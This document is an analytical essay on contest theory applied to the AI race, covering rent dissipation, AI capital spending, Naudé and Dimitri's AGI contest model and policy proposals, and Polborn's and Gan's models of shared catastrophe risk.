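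The result can be unpredictable even when budgets are public, because laboratories also choose which projects to gamble on. *Choosing your own luck* models a contest in which each contestant picks both its effort and the random noise added to its output. Suppose two laboratories competing for a prize worth 100 each spend exactly 50, and each picks risky projects that make its output equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. For either laboratory, one more unit of average output costs 1 and raises the chance of winning by at most one percentage point, which is worth 1. Neither can gain by changing its budget or its gambles, so this is an equilibrium with fixed spending, and the payoffs are again zero.

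### How much luck the result survives

The all-pay auction assumes that spending alone decides who wins, which is false of research, but its prediction that equal contestants expect no profit also holds in contests with a fair amount of luck. Under Tullock's formula, two equal contestants expect no profit when *r* is 2. When *r* is higher, they have to randomise their spending. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) proved in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that there is a symmetric equilibrium in which the contestants still expect no profit.

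The reason is that the cycle of outbidding and quitting starts while luck still has a substantial effect on who wins. When *r* is 3, a contestant facing a rival who spends 50 does best to spend about 65, and still loses nearly a third of the time. Against a rival who spends 55, it does best to spend nothing. Ewerhart calls a contest "elastic" if contestants always respond to a known bid by either exceeding it or abstaining, and proves that at most one contestant expects a profit in any equilibrium of such a contest.

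Other work extends the result to unequal contestants and other formulas. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found that a class of contest success functions has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as the all-pay auction. Other equilibria could still have had different payoffs, but Ewerhart (2015), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gives conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs and expected spending as the all-pay auction. For the difference form, *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* shows a similar result as the contest becomes more decisive, with at least two contestants bidding up to the second-highest valuation and any others eventually dropping out.

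*A Nested Contest* (Amegashie, 2012) adds luck by blending a Tullock lottery with an all-pay auction, as if the top spender had some chance of winning automatically and the lottery decided otherwise. An equilibrium in fixed efforts can then exist only if the contestants are unequal enough. If they are equal, even a 10 percent chance of an automatic win rules out such an equilibrium, because breaking a tie by spending one more dollar raises a contestant's chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

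In AI, luck can affect how much progress a company's spending produces, or whether its progress wins the prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game with only the second kind of luck. In each round, two companies choose between a safe step, worth 1 unit of progress, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each. Only the company ahead at the end can take the prize, but the more unsafe steps it has taken, the more likely it is to suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Progress determines who leads, as in an all-pay auction, but neither company knows when the race will end or whether the leader will keep what it wins.

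Gan's model is further from the all-pay auction, because the laboratory that is first may still lose the market, for example if customers switch to a later model. With Gan's fitted value for decisiveness, a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the commercial prize 55 percent of the time, whereas in an all-pay race it would win every time. The fitted value rests on assumptions, so the 55 percent is not evidence against the all-pay auction. The all-pay auction is a good approximation if more computing power reliably produces the better system and the better system takes most of the market. If either relationship is weak enough to bring *r* well below 2, the all-pay auction overstates what evenly matched laboratories will spend and wrongly predicts that they will make no profit.

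## How much of the prize is spent in competing for it

Economists measure how much of the prize a contest consumes by its *rent dissipation*, where "rent" means the prize. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) defines this as the total cost of competing divided by the value of the prize. If two laboratories each spend 25 competing for a prize worth 100, rent dissipation is 50 percent.

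In a Tullock contest each of *n* equal contestants spends *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², so together they spend a fraction *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize:

| Contestants | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | Highest *r* for which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 100% (*r* = 2) |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% (*r* = 1.5) |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 100% (*r* ≈ 1.1) |

In an all-pay auction between equals, rent dissipation averages 100 percent for any number of contestants. It is lower when they are unequal, but then the percentage depends on whose valuation one uses. In the earlier example, where the prize is worth 100 to one laboratory and 80 to the other, they spend 72 between them on average, which is 72 percent of the stronger laboratory's valuation and 90 percent of the weaker one's.

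### Why rational contestants do not overspend on average

With two contestants and *r* = 3, the formula gives rent dissipation of 150 percent. Tullock returned to such cases throughout the 1980s because they seemed to show that contestants could together spend more than the prize was worth. Baye and colleagues showed in 1994 that this is a mistake. With two contestants, the formula does not hold when *r* is above 2, because each contestant would do better by spending nothing than by spending the amount the formula gives.

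Their proof starts from the fact that a contestant can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so in equilibrium nobody expects a loss. The contestants' expected payoffs add up to the prize, which one of them wins, minus their expected total spending. Since none of those payoffs is negative, expected total spending cannot exceed the prize. They state the theorem for two contestants, but the same reasoning works for any number.

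In a single contest, total spending can still exceed the prize. When two equal bidders compete for a prize of 100 in an all-pay auction, each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so the bids add up to more than 100 half the time and to more than 150 one time in eight. As the number of equal bidders grows, the chance that total bids exceed the prize falls towards about 44 percent. With two bidders, the winner bids 67 on average and gains a net 33, while the loser forfeits an average bid of 33. So if the laboratories in the AGI race together spent more than the prize, that alone would not show that any of them had miscalculated.

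### How overspending on average can still arise

The proof assumes that contestants know what the prize is worth. Suppose two laboratories believe it is worth 100 when it is really worth 40. In an all-pay auction they spend a combined 100 on average, which is 250 percent of the true prize, and in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1 they spend a combined 50, or 125 percent. The more contestants there are, the smaller the overestimate that leads them to spend more than the prize is worth. With *r* = 1, two contestants overspend only if they believe the prize is worth more than twice its true value, but ten overspend if they overestimate it by an eighth.

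*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that contestants can overspend when they overestimate how much their own effort matters. Suppose five laboratories compete for 100 with *r* = 1, and each thinks its own dollars count double. Each spends about 22, expecting to win a third of the time, although its real chance is one in five. Together they spend 111, whereas with accurate beliefs they would spend 80. With only two laboratories, the same mistake lowers total spending from 50 to 44, because each thinks it is so far ahead that spending more would add little. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that overconfidence always draws more contestants in.

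Even when competitors make no mistakes, the prize can be worth more to the winner than to society. A founder who wants to be remembered as the person who built AGI could rationally spend more than the technology ever earns.

The winner's gain can also come from its rivals' losses, a familiar problem in patent races. Suppose two companies each have a business worth 50, and the first to build AGI takes all the other's customers and earns another 20 from new ones. The winner ends up with 120 and the loser with nothing, so the prize is 120. In an all-pay auction, the two together spend 120 on average, which is the whole prize and six times the new profit. Each company had 50 before the race and can now expect to end up with nothing. Staying out would not help either company, because it would still lose its business.

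Some AI investment seems to be defensive. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an analysis of whether AI is a financial bubble, the big cloud companies build data centres partly because they may otherwise lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

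### Does AI investment use up most of the value of AGI?

*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) comes close to the view that AI companies are using up the prize with what they spend competing for it. It compares training AI models to educating people for a job market in which the very best earn far more than the merely good, and argues that firms have an incentive to overinvest just to stay ahead.

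Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes xAI, up to $88 billion. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

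The share of the prize spent in competing for it is the cost of the whole race divided by the value of the whole prize, so one year's investment is of little use on its own. Suppose the companies spend $1 trillion a year for five years. With interest at 10 percent, that comes to about $6.1 trillion by the end. If winning brings an extra $1 trillion of profit every year from then on, the prize is worth $10 trillion at the same interest rate, and the companies have spent 61 percent of it. They would use up more than half of the prize only if the extra profit were below about $1.2 trillion a year.

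People who expect AGI to transform the economy usually have in mind a prize much larger than current spending on the race. *Keep the Future Human* points out that labour costs are a large part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so replacing even a fraction of workers would bring in trillions of dollars a year. Revenue is not profit, and several companies might share it. But someone who thinks AGI will be enormously profitable for whoever gets there first should doubt that current spending uses up most of the prize. That claim is more plausible for someone who expects modest profits or a much longer race.

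The calculation also treats every dollar of capital spending as a bid for AGI, when much of it serves existing customers. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* offers a way to separate spending that serves customers from the cost of racing. AI infrastructure pays for itself if each year's revenue covers running costs, a year's share of the construction cost and the return that investors require. If $800 billion of data centres last five years and investors require 10 percent, revenue has to be $240 billion a year on top of running costs. If customers pay that much, the companies have lost nothing even if a rival builds AGI first. If revenue falls $60 billion a year short, only that shortfall is a cost of racing.

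Cash flow is a poor guide to this shortfall. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, but a company pays for a data centre before it earns anything from it. Investors may be worried about the spending, which contributed to a fall of more than $1 trillion in the value of Nasdaq 100 companies on 30 October. A poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed.

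Counting only the laboratories' spending gives a much smaller figure. The research group Epoch AI, in *Our latest work* (2026), puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. If three laboratories each spent that much and devoted half of it to research, as in Gan's baseline, together they would spend $60 billion a year on the race. The table repeats the five-year calculation for both measures.

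| Counted as contest spending | Extra profit of $0.5 trillion a year | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending, $1 trillion a year | 122% | 61% | 31% |
| Three laboratories' research, $60 billion a year | 7% | 4% | 2% |

The bottom row is probably too low, because Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $640 billion. Even so, the range is too wide for anyone to calculate rent dissipation from the companies' accounts. That would require knowing which spending the race caused and what that spending would be worth to a company that lost.

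### Why spending on the prize can still be useful

Rent dissipation measures what the contestants give up, not what society loses. Two lobbyists fighting over a monopoly produce nothing that anyone else wants, but AI laboratories produce models that people use, and these have quickly become cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, in less than 18 months, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year for frontier models in *The Price of Progress*.

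Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. Some of the fall in price may also come from companies selling below cost, with shareholders paying for part of the users' gain. More importantly, slower research would also have made AI cheaper, only later, so the benefit to weigh against the cost of racing is that users get cheaper models sooner.

Falling prices also shrink the prize. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance drops fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter. They suggest that the developer can charge a premium only briefly before competition and better technology bring the price down. If the same happened with AGI, the laboratories might spend more than they earned back, while users gained enormously. Private dissipation would then be very high, but the money would not have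 been wasted.

Competition can lead to too much research even when research makes the prize bigger. Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, studied contests in which effort enlarges the prize. Each contestant's effort helps the others by enlarging the prize and hurts them by lowering their chances of winning it. Chung found that the harm outweighs the help, so contestants spend too much.

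Suppose that laboratories spending *X* in total create a prize worth 20√*X*, and that each laboratory's chance of winning equals its share of the spending.

| | Total spending | Prize | Prize minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the laboratories jointly | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Two competing laboratories | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| Ten competing laboratories | 361 | 380 | 19 |

Even the best plan involves spending half the prize, and none of that spending is waste. Two competing laboratories spend 75 percent of the prize, but competition reduces what they keep by only 25 units, from 100 to 75.

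This calculation covers only the laboratories. Suppose users gain as much from the technology as the laboratories do, so that its total value is 40√*X*. The best level of spending is then 400, and both groups of competitors spend too little. Ten laboratories produce a net gain to society of 399, out of a possible 400, although they keep almost nothing themselves. Patent races raise the same difficulty. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) describes their effect on innovation as hard to assess because a firm ignores what its invention is worth to others, which pushes it to spend too little, but counts what it takes from rivals as a gain, which pushes it to spend too much.

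Some of the money spent competing is a transfer rather than a cost to society. If a chip that costs 10 to make sells for 40 because laboratories are bidding for it, 30 goes to the chipmaker's owners. The cost to society is the 10 of materials and labour, plus whatever another buyer would have gained from the chip beyond its price. The same applies to a bonus that lures a researcher from one laboratory to another.

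Low rent dissipation does not guarantee low waste. Lobbyists are estimated to spend surprisingly little relative to what they stand to gain, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, explains the paradox with prizes that several contestants can win at once, but finds that such prizes also increase total effort and social waste. In AI, the largest loss might not appear in the companies' accounts. As Gan points out, the laboratories' joint payoff leaves out the benefits to consumers and the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone else. A laboratory that gets ahead by skipping a month of safety tests saves money, so rent dissipation falls even if the risk to the public rises.

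## Naudé and Dimitri's all-pay contest model of an AGI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model implied that AI teams take more risks when more of them compete, but it did not show how a government could change the number of teams. To study this, the economists Naudé and Dimitri built a contest model in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018, revised for a journal in 2019), in which teams decide whether to enter the race and how much to spend. They use the model to argue for taxing AGI and for public procurement, in which governments would commission and buy the technology. The model's short algebra supports much less of this advice than the text suggests.

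### Why only one team enters

A team that puts in effort *x* wins with probability

*p* = *ax* / (*b* + *X*),

where *X* is the total effort of all the teams. The number *a* is the highest chance of success that the team could ever reach, however much it spent. The number *b* represents the difficulty of the research, which keeps a team's chance below *a* even when it has no rivals. Each unit of effort costs *c*, and the prize is worth 1.

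Naudé and Dimitri call their model an all-pay contest because losers pay too. It uses Tullock's formula with *r* = 1 and adds a chance that nobody wins. The biggest spender can lose, unlike in an all-pay auction.

Naudé and Dimitri make the unusual assumption that a team maximises its chance of winning, not its profit, as long as it does not expect to lose money. This might describe a laboratory whose founders want to be first and whose investors want at least to get their money back.

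Extra effort always raises a team's chance, so the team keeps spending until it only just breaks even. Each unit of its effort brings in *a*/(*b* + *X*) on average and costs *c*. The two are equal when total effort is

*X* = *a*/*c* − *b*,

which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.1. The coefficient is then 3, so a team on its own puts in 3 units of effort, at a cost of 0.3, and has a 30 percent chance of building AGI. It spends everything it expects to win, even though it has no rival.

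Suppose the leader faces a weaker rival with an *a* of 0.3 and the same *b* and *c*, which gives the rival a coefficient of 2. The rival starts alone, with an effort of 2. The leader then adds 1, which takes the total to 3. Each unit of the rival's effort now brings in only 0.075 and still costs 0.1, so the rival cuts back to 1. The leader raises its effort to 2, the rival drops out, and the leader ends up at 3. In equilibrium, only the team with the highest coefficient enters. If several teams tie for the highest, they can divide the 3 units among themselves in any way.

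Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams competing to build AGI will probably never be very large, because AGI is so difficult. In *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, a column for general readers, they welcome this because they think AGI is harder to control when more teams compete.

But in Naudé and Dimitri's model, a harder problem, with a lower *a* or a higher *b*, reduces how much the entrant spends, not how many teams enter. Unless teams tie, one team enters, or none if AGI is so hard that every coefficient is zero or negative. As evidence that there are few contenders, Naudé and Dimitri note that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning, and they estimate that about half a dozen teams are serious contenders for AGI. Six contenders would fit the model only if they were exactly tied.

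The weaker team stays out because the leader maximises its chance of winning rather than its profit. If both teams maximised profit, both would enter, the leader with an effort of about 0.96 and the rival with about 0.47. Their combined effort would be 1.4, less than half the leader's effort when it is the only entrant. The chance that either builds AGI would be 22 percent instead of 30, even though two teams were competing.

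### Which goal draws rivals in

Naudé and Dimitri also consider a leader that maximises profit while its rival still maximises its chance of winning. Without a rival, this leader would choose an effort of 1, which gives it a 20 percent chance of AGI and an expected profit of 0.1. Any rival with a coefficient above 1 can enter against that effort. The rival with a coefficient of 2 enters with an effort of 1.25, and the leader cuts its own to 0.75. The weaker team then has a 12.5 percent chance of winning, compared with 10 percent for the leader.

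This is their Proposition 2, and the reasoning is sound: a leader that holds back to protect its profit no longer deters competitors. The paragraph that introduces the model mistakenly reverses the result, with more competitors entering when the leader maximises its chance of success. The paper's conclusion, though garbled in wording, matches the proposition.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes investors will slow the race by demanding profits. In the example, a leader that switches to maximising profit cuts its effort by three quarters, but total effort falls only from 3 to 2 because the rival offsets much of the cut.

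### A second prize

Naudé and Dimitri's first proposal is a prize for an advanced AI system that falls short of AGI. A team collects this "second prize," as they call it, if its own work produces the lesser system but not AGI, whether or not the team comes second.

Suppose the second prize is worth 0.4 and the leading team's chance of winning it is at most 0.5. With unlimited effort, the team could then expect 0.4 from AGI and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the second prize, or 0.6 in total. The coefficient becomes 0.6/0.1 − 1 = 5, so the team raises its effort from 3 to 5. Its chance of building AGI rises from 30 to 33 percent, and its chance of winning the second prize is 42 percent. Naudé and Dimitri's formula gives the chance of AGI as 50 percent, but that figure is the team's average winnings from both prizes.

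With a second prize, at most one team still enters, because Naudé and Dimitri's corollary says that only the team with the highest coefficient takes part. Yet they write in two places that the second prize brings in more competitors, and in another that it may reduce the number who can afford to take part. A second prize could lead one team to enter a race that nobody would otherwise enter, or replace the leader with a team that is better at building the lesser system.

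Naudé and Dimitri recognise that a second prize makes AGI more likely, and say that this would make public control more urgent. They recommend the prize anyway, because they expect more investment to raise the quality of the research and so make AGI friendlier. This is an extra assumption, since the model doesn't represent quality. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) still treat the second prize and the teams' goals as important to how safe the resulting AGI is in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*.

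Naudé gives another reason for a second prize in a 2019 article republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht. He argues that it would stop the race from being winner-takes-all, so teams would cooperate more and compete less intensely. But in the model only one team enters, so it has nobody to cooperate with, and the prize makes it work harder.

A better argument would be that the prize gives teams a goal other than AGI. A laboratory that could earn a good return from a limited system might stop there. The model cannot represent this choice, because the same effort produces both kinds of system in fixed proportions.

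### A tax on unfriendly AGI

Naudé and Dimitri also propose taxing the team that builds AGI, at a rate that depends on how friendly the AGI is to human interests. The rate would range from zero for a perfectly friendly AGI to 100 percent for the least friendly. They compare the 100 percent rate to nationalisation.

If the leading team expects a rate of 50 percent, its coefficient falls to 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1. Its effort drops from 3 to 1, and its chance of building AGI drops from 30 to 20 percent. If it expects a rate of 75 percent or more, it does not enter.

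Naudé argues in the UNU-MERIT article that firms would be afraid to cut corners if the state could take their product. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the model, where a team chooses only how much effort to put in and the friendliness of its AGI is fixed. The tax therefore works like any other tax on the prize, and reduces the danger only by making AGI less likely.

Their case is stronger if the model includes the missing choice between careful and careless work. For a team that only has to break even, a 50 percent tax is equivalent to doubling its costs. Suppose the team could avoid the tax by working carefully, which would raise its unit cost from 0.1 to 0.16. A careful team would put in 1.5 units of effort and have a 24 percent chance of success, compared with 20 percent for a careless team that paid the tax. The team would therefore choose to be careful, and would do so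 as long as working carefully raised its costs by less than 100 percent. In the later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms do choose between speed and safety.

In practice, the government has to judge how friendly an AGI is after someone has built it, and it cannot collect much from a company whose AGI has already caused a catastrophe.

A tax in only one country could also shift the lead to a team in another. If the leader pays a 50 percent tax and the weaker rival is in a country without one, the leader's coefficient is 1 and the rival's is still 2. The rival then takes the lead, and total effort falls only to 2. If both countries impose the tax, the rival's coefficient is 0.5, so the leader stays ahead with an effort of 1.

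Naudé accepts that the tax may need better global coordination but argues that not every government would have to take part. According to the UNU-MERIT article, the United States, China and Europe do the vast bulk of AI research, so an agreement among them would cover most of the serious AI teams. A tax haven with no such team could undermine the tax only if a laboratory could move its people and computers or book its profits there. The harder part would be getting the United States and China to trust each other to collect the tax.

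### Patents, and the policies together

Naudé and Dimitri also want governments to amend patent law before AGI arrives. An AGI might produce inventions, and if its owner could patent them all, being first would be worth far more. They expect this to bring more teams into the race, but leave the modelling to future work. In the existing model, a larger prize raises effort but does not add entrants. If patents doubled the prize, the leading team's effort would rise from 3 to 7.

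The table shows what the leading team does under each policy, provided that no rival overtakes it.

| | Effort | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 3 | 30% |
| Second prize of 0.4 | 5 | 33% |
| 50 percent tax on AGI | 1 | 20% |
| Second prize and tax together | 3 | 30% |
| Patents double the prize | 7 | 35% |

Naudé and Dimitri recommend a tax on unfriendly AGI together with public procurement, which they would also use to fund the second prize. With these numbers, a tax on AGI and a second prize exactly offset each other.

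### The case for public procurement

The argument for procurement depends less on the model. A government that pays for a technology can specify what it wants. Naudé and Dimitri suggest contracts that limit an AGI's autonomy, or that require developers to test it in a virtual world first. The contracts could also get firms to work together, and European Union law already provides for "innovation partnerships" between public authorities and the companies they select.

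Naudé and Dimitri add that AGI is a public good that one successful project could supply to every country. A coalition of governments such as the EU could therefore develop it for everyone and prevent a private monopoly from keeping the gains. They acknowledge that this would amount to nationalisation.

*Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2021) describes the EU's pre-commercial procurement, in which a public authority describes a need that no existing product meets and invites several companies to propose designs. The authority picks some of them to build prototypes, then has at least two produce a few units for testing. Danish hospitals used this process to obtain robots that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light, and hospitals around the world used the robots during the COVID-19 pandemic. Naudé and Dimitri also cite an estimate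 by Czarnitzki and colleagues that innovation contracts added €13 billion to German companies' sales of new products and services in 2012, while ordinary government contracts had no detectable effect.

In the 2021 paper's model, a company chooses how ethical to make its product, and a more ethical product is more likely to win government funding. Suppose the first million euros of research would add one percentage point to the chance of success, and a successful product would earn €80 million. The research would bring in only €0.8 million on average, so the company does not invest. If the government pays €30 million more for success than for failure, the same research would bring in €1.1 million on average, and the company invests.

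The model leaves out the conflict between safety and speed that makes an AGI race dangerous. In the model, money spent on ethics raises the chance of technical success as much as any other research money, so taking care never slows a company down. A company that fails to win government funding gives up, whereas a rich AI laboratory could carry on without it. Naudé and Dimitri say their paper covers only the risks of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

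Their 2018 model supports a better argument for procurement, which they do not make. Since only the most competitive team enters, a government could pick a careful team and pay enough of its costs to drive the others out. If the government covered 40 percent of the weaker rival's costs, the rival's coefficient would rise from 2 to 4 and the private leader would quit. Total effort would rise from 3 to 4, but the chance of AGI would fall from 30 to 24 percent, and the government could inspect the remaining team's methods. This works only if the leader quits once it expects to lose money.

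Procurement could also increase the danger by making research more open. Naudé and Dimitri cite Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

A second prize of 0.4 would also be expensive, at 40 percent of the value of winning the race. If AGI is worth $10 trillion to the winner, as in the earlier calculation of investment, the second prize would have to be $4 trillion. By comparison, public authorities in the EU spend a little over €2 trillion a year on everything they buy.

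## Contests in which effort raises the risk of a catastrophe for everyone

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, more effort makes AGI more likely but no more dangerous. Other economists have changed the standard contest so that effort also raises the risk of a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that any contestant can cause and all of them suffer. The winner then benefits only if the outcome is safe, and the probability of a safe outcome, *q*, falls as the contestants try harder.

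Suppose two careful laboratories compete for a prize of 100, and *q*, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, is 90 percent. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 45. If one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent and *q* falls to 80 percent, so it expects 48 and its rival 32. If the rival also cuts corners, their chances are even again, *q* falls to 70 percent and each expects 35. Each laboratory does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, but when both do so, each expects less than if both had been careful.

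How bad this gets depends on whose carelessness counts: only the most reckless developer's in Polborn's model, but every laboratory's in Gan's.

### Why everyone matches the most reckless developer

In Polborn's model, *x* measures both the restraint that a developer drops and the strength of its technology. Tullock's formula turns these strengths into chances of winning, and a catastrophe costs every player 1. A player who survives gets *v*ᵢ for winning and nothing for losing, so its expected payoff is

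*q* × *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ − (1 − *q*),

where *q* depends only on the highest *x*.

A player with a *v* of 0.1 would accept at most one chance of catastrophe for every ten chances of winning. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton first heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any risk of that, which corresponds to a *v* of zero. He later settled on a chance of about three in a million as the limit.

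In any equilibrium in fixed efforts, all the developers choose the same *x*. Suppose *r* is 3, one developer chooses 10 and the other chooses 9. The developer at 9 wins 42 percent of the time. If it moved up to 10, it would win half the time without raising the risk, because its rival is already at 10. So it moves up, even if it cares far less about winning than its rival does.

The player who most values winning determines how high the common level has to be, because if that player has no reason to go further, nobody else does either. Suppose both developers are at a level that carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that risk rises in proportion to *x*. A developer that raises its *x* by a tenth increases the risk to 11 percent and its chance of winning safely from 45 to about 51 percent. With a *v* of 0.1, those roughly 6 extra points of winning are worth only 0.6, less than the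 1 point of added risk, so the developer stays put. With a *v* of 0.5 they are worth 3, so it goes ahead, and its rival follows to avoid falling behind.

For the same reason, dropping all restraint is always an equilibrium: a developer that alone holds back loses ground without making anyone safer.

### A small prize and a large risk

To find the safest equilibrium between two equal developers, suppose that one of them raises its *x* by 1 percent. Its chance of winning goes up by *r*/4 percentage points. The probability of catastrophe, 1 − *q*, goes up by 1 percent of its current value. The better chance of winning is worth *q* × (*r*/4) × *v*, since a winner collects only if nothing goes wrong. The added risk costs (1 − *q*) × (1 + *v*/2), since a catastrophe takes away an even chance of the prize on top of the loss of 1. The developers stop when the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

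(1 − *q*)/*q* = *rv*/(4 + 2*v*).

If both value winning at a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, the right-hand side is *r*/42. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 15, or about 7 percent, when the decisiveness *r* is 3, and about 42 percent when *r* is 30.

Each developer would expect to gain 0.05 if both stayed safe. At a decisiveness of 30, each expects to lose 0.39, almost four times the value of the whole prize. Well-informed players in an ordinary contest never have to accept an expected net loss, because they can stay out. Here, a developer that stays out can still be harmed by a catastrophe that the other causes.

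Polborn proves that if a contest is decisive enough, the only equilibrium is for all players to be as reckless as possible, however little they value winning. In the example, if dropping all restraint carried a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, the developers would do so whenever *r* was above 18.

The theorem is less alarming when the prize is tiny. At a decisiveness of 30, a developer whose technology is 10 percent stronger than its rival's already wins 95 percent of the time. If *v* were a thousandth instead of a tenth, a 42 percent risk would require a decisiveness of about 2,900, at which an advantage of a tenth of 1 percent would win 95 percent of the time. Competition over AI is very unlikely to be that decisive. The result matters more for developers who would accept a substantial risk to win.

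The figures of 7 and 42 percent are also the best case. Every higher level of risk is also an equilibrium if all players choose it, because each has more to lose by going further and still nothing to gain by pulling back alone. Polborn adopts Hirshleifer's argument that players will naturally settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them, and notes that it is the only equilibrium if they move in turn and see each other's choices. AI laboratories, however, see rather little of each other's safety work. If one wrongly believes that its rival has dropped more restraint, its best response is to drop as much itself, and the rival then has a good reason to do the same.

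Polborn also considers what happens if a higher *x* costs money. Players who value winning about equally still choose the same *x*, but one who values it much less may choose a lower *x*. A high enough cost prevents maximal recklessness even in a very decisive contest.

### How Gan models shared danger

The assumption that risk depends only on the most reckless player suits a danger like igniting the atmosphere, where the same physical threshold applies to everyone. It suits AI less well if each laboratory's own system might escape control, because a second careless laboratory then adds to the danger from the first. In Gan's model, three laboratories moving at the same pace each contribute a third of the hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three would have earned.

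The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later stage by 64 percent, but slowing down to gain that year also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. At full speed, the benefit of slowing down to gain knowledge is about four times as large as the harm from longer exposure.

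Gan calls the net benefit of delay the *value of a month*. It measures how much one more month for everyone would reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period. Each percentage point of reduction multiplies everyone's chance of a safe outcome by about 1.01. The value of a month is 8.3 percentage points when the laboratories race at full speed, and it falls as they slow down because there is less danger left to remove.

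Without any learning about safety, delay would only prolong the exposure to risk, and Gan finds that even a common rule would not slow the industry down. Anyone who thinks safety research makes little progress until the dangerous systems exist should therefore expect much less benefit from a slower pace than the model suggests.

### The three parts of the racing condition

A laboratory that arrives a month later than planned loses money in two ways. It waits longer for its earnings, which lowers their value by 0.25 percent at the discount rate Gan assumes, and it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. Suppose three laboratories compete for a prize worth 300 and each keeps a stake of 100 if there is no catastrophe, so that each expects 200. A month's delay lowers a laboratory's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent and its expected earnings from 200 to 195, a loss of 2.5 percent.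 The two losses total 2.75 percent.

Slowing down lowers the risk of catastrophe, but a laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. It also ignores the benefit of that reduction to its rivals. It will accept the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

If all three delayed together, nobody would fall behind and the whole hazard reduction would count. Delay would then be worthwhile for them as long as the value of a month was at least 0.25 percent. The racing laboratory's much higher requirement has three parts:

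| What makes up the requirement | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer for earnings | 0.25 |
| Counting only a third of the hazard | 0.50 |
| Losing ground in the contest | 7.5 |

The middle row is the *hazard externality*, the effect of each laboratory bearing only part of the danger that its speed creates. For *n* laboratories, the general condition is that they race until the value of a month equals

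*n* × (the discount rate) + *k*(*n* − 1)*V*/(*V* + *nB*),

where *V* is the prize, *B* is the stake that each laboratory keeps and *k* is the decisiveness of a head start. In the baseline *k* is 0.075 a month.

### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan calculates the outcome when the laboratories race, and the outcome when a common rule sets the same research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff.

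| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, head start twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

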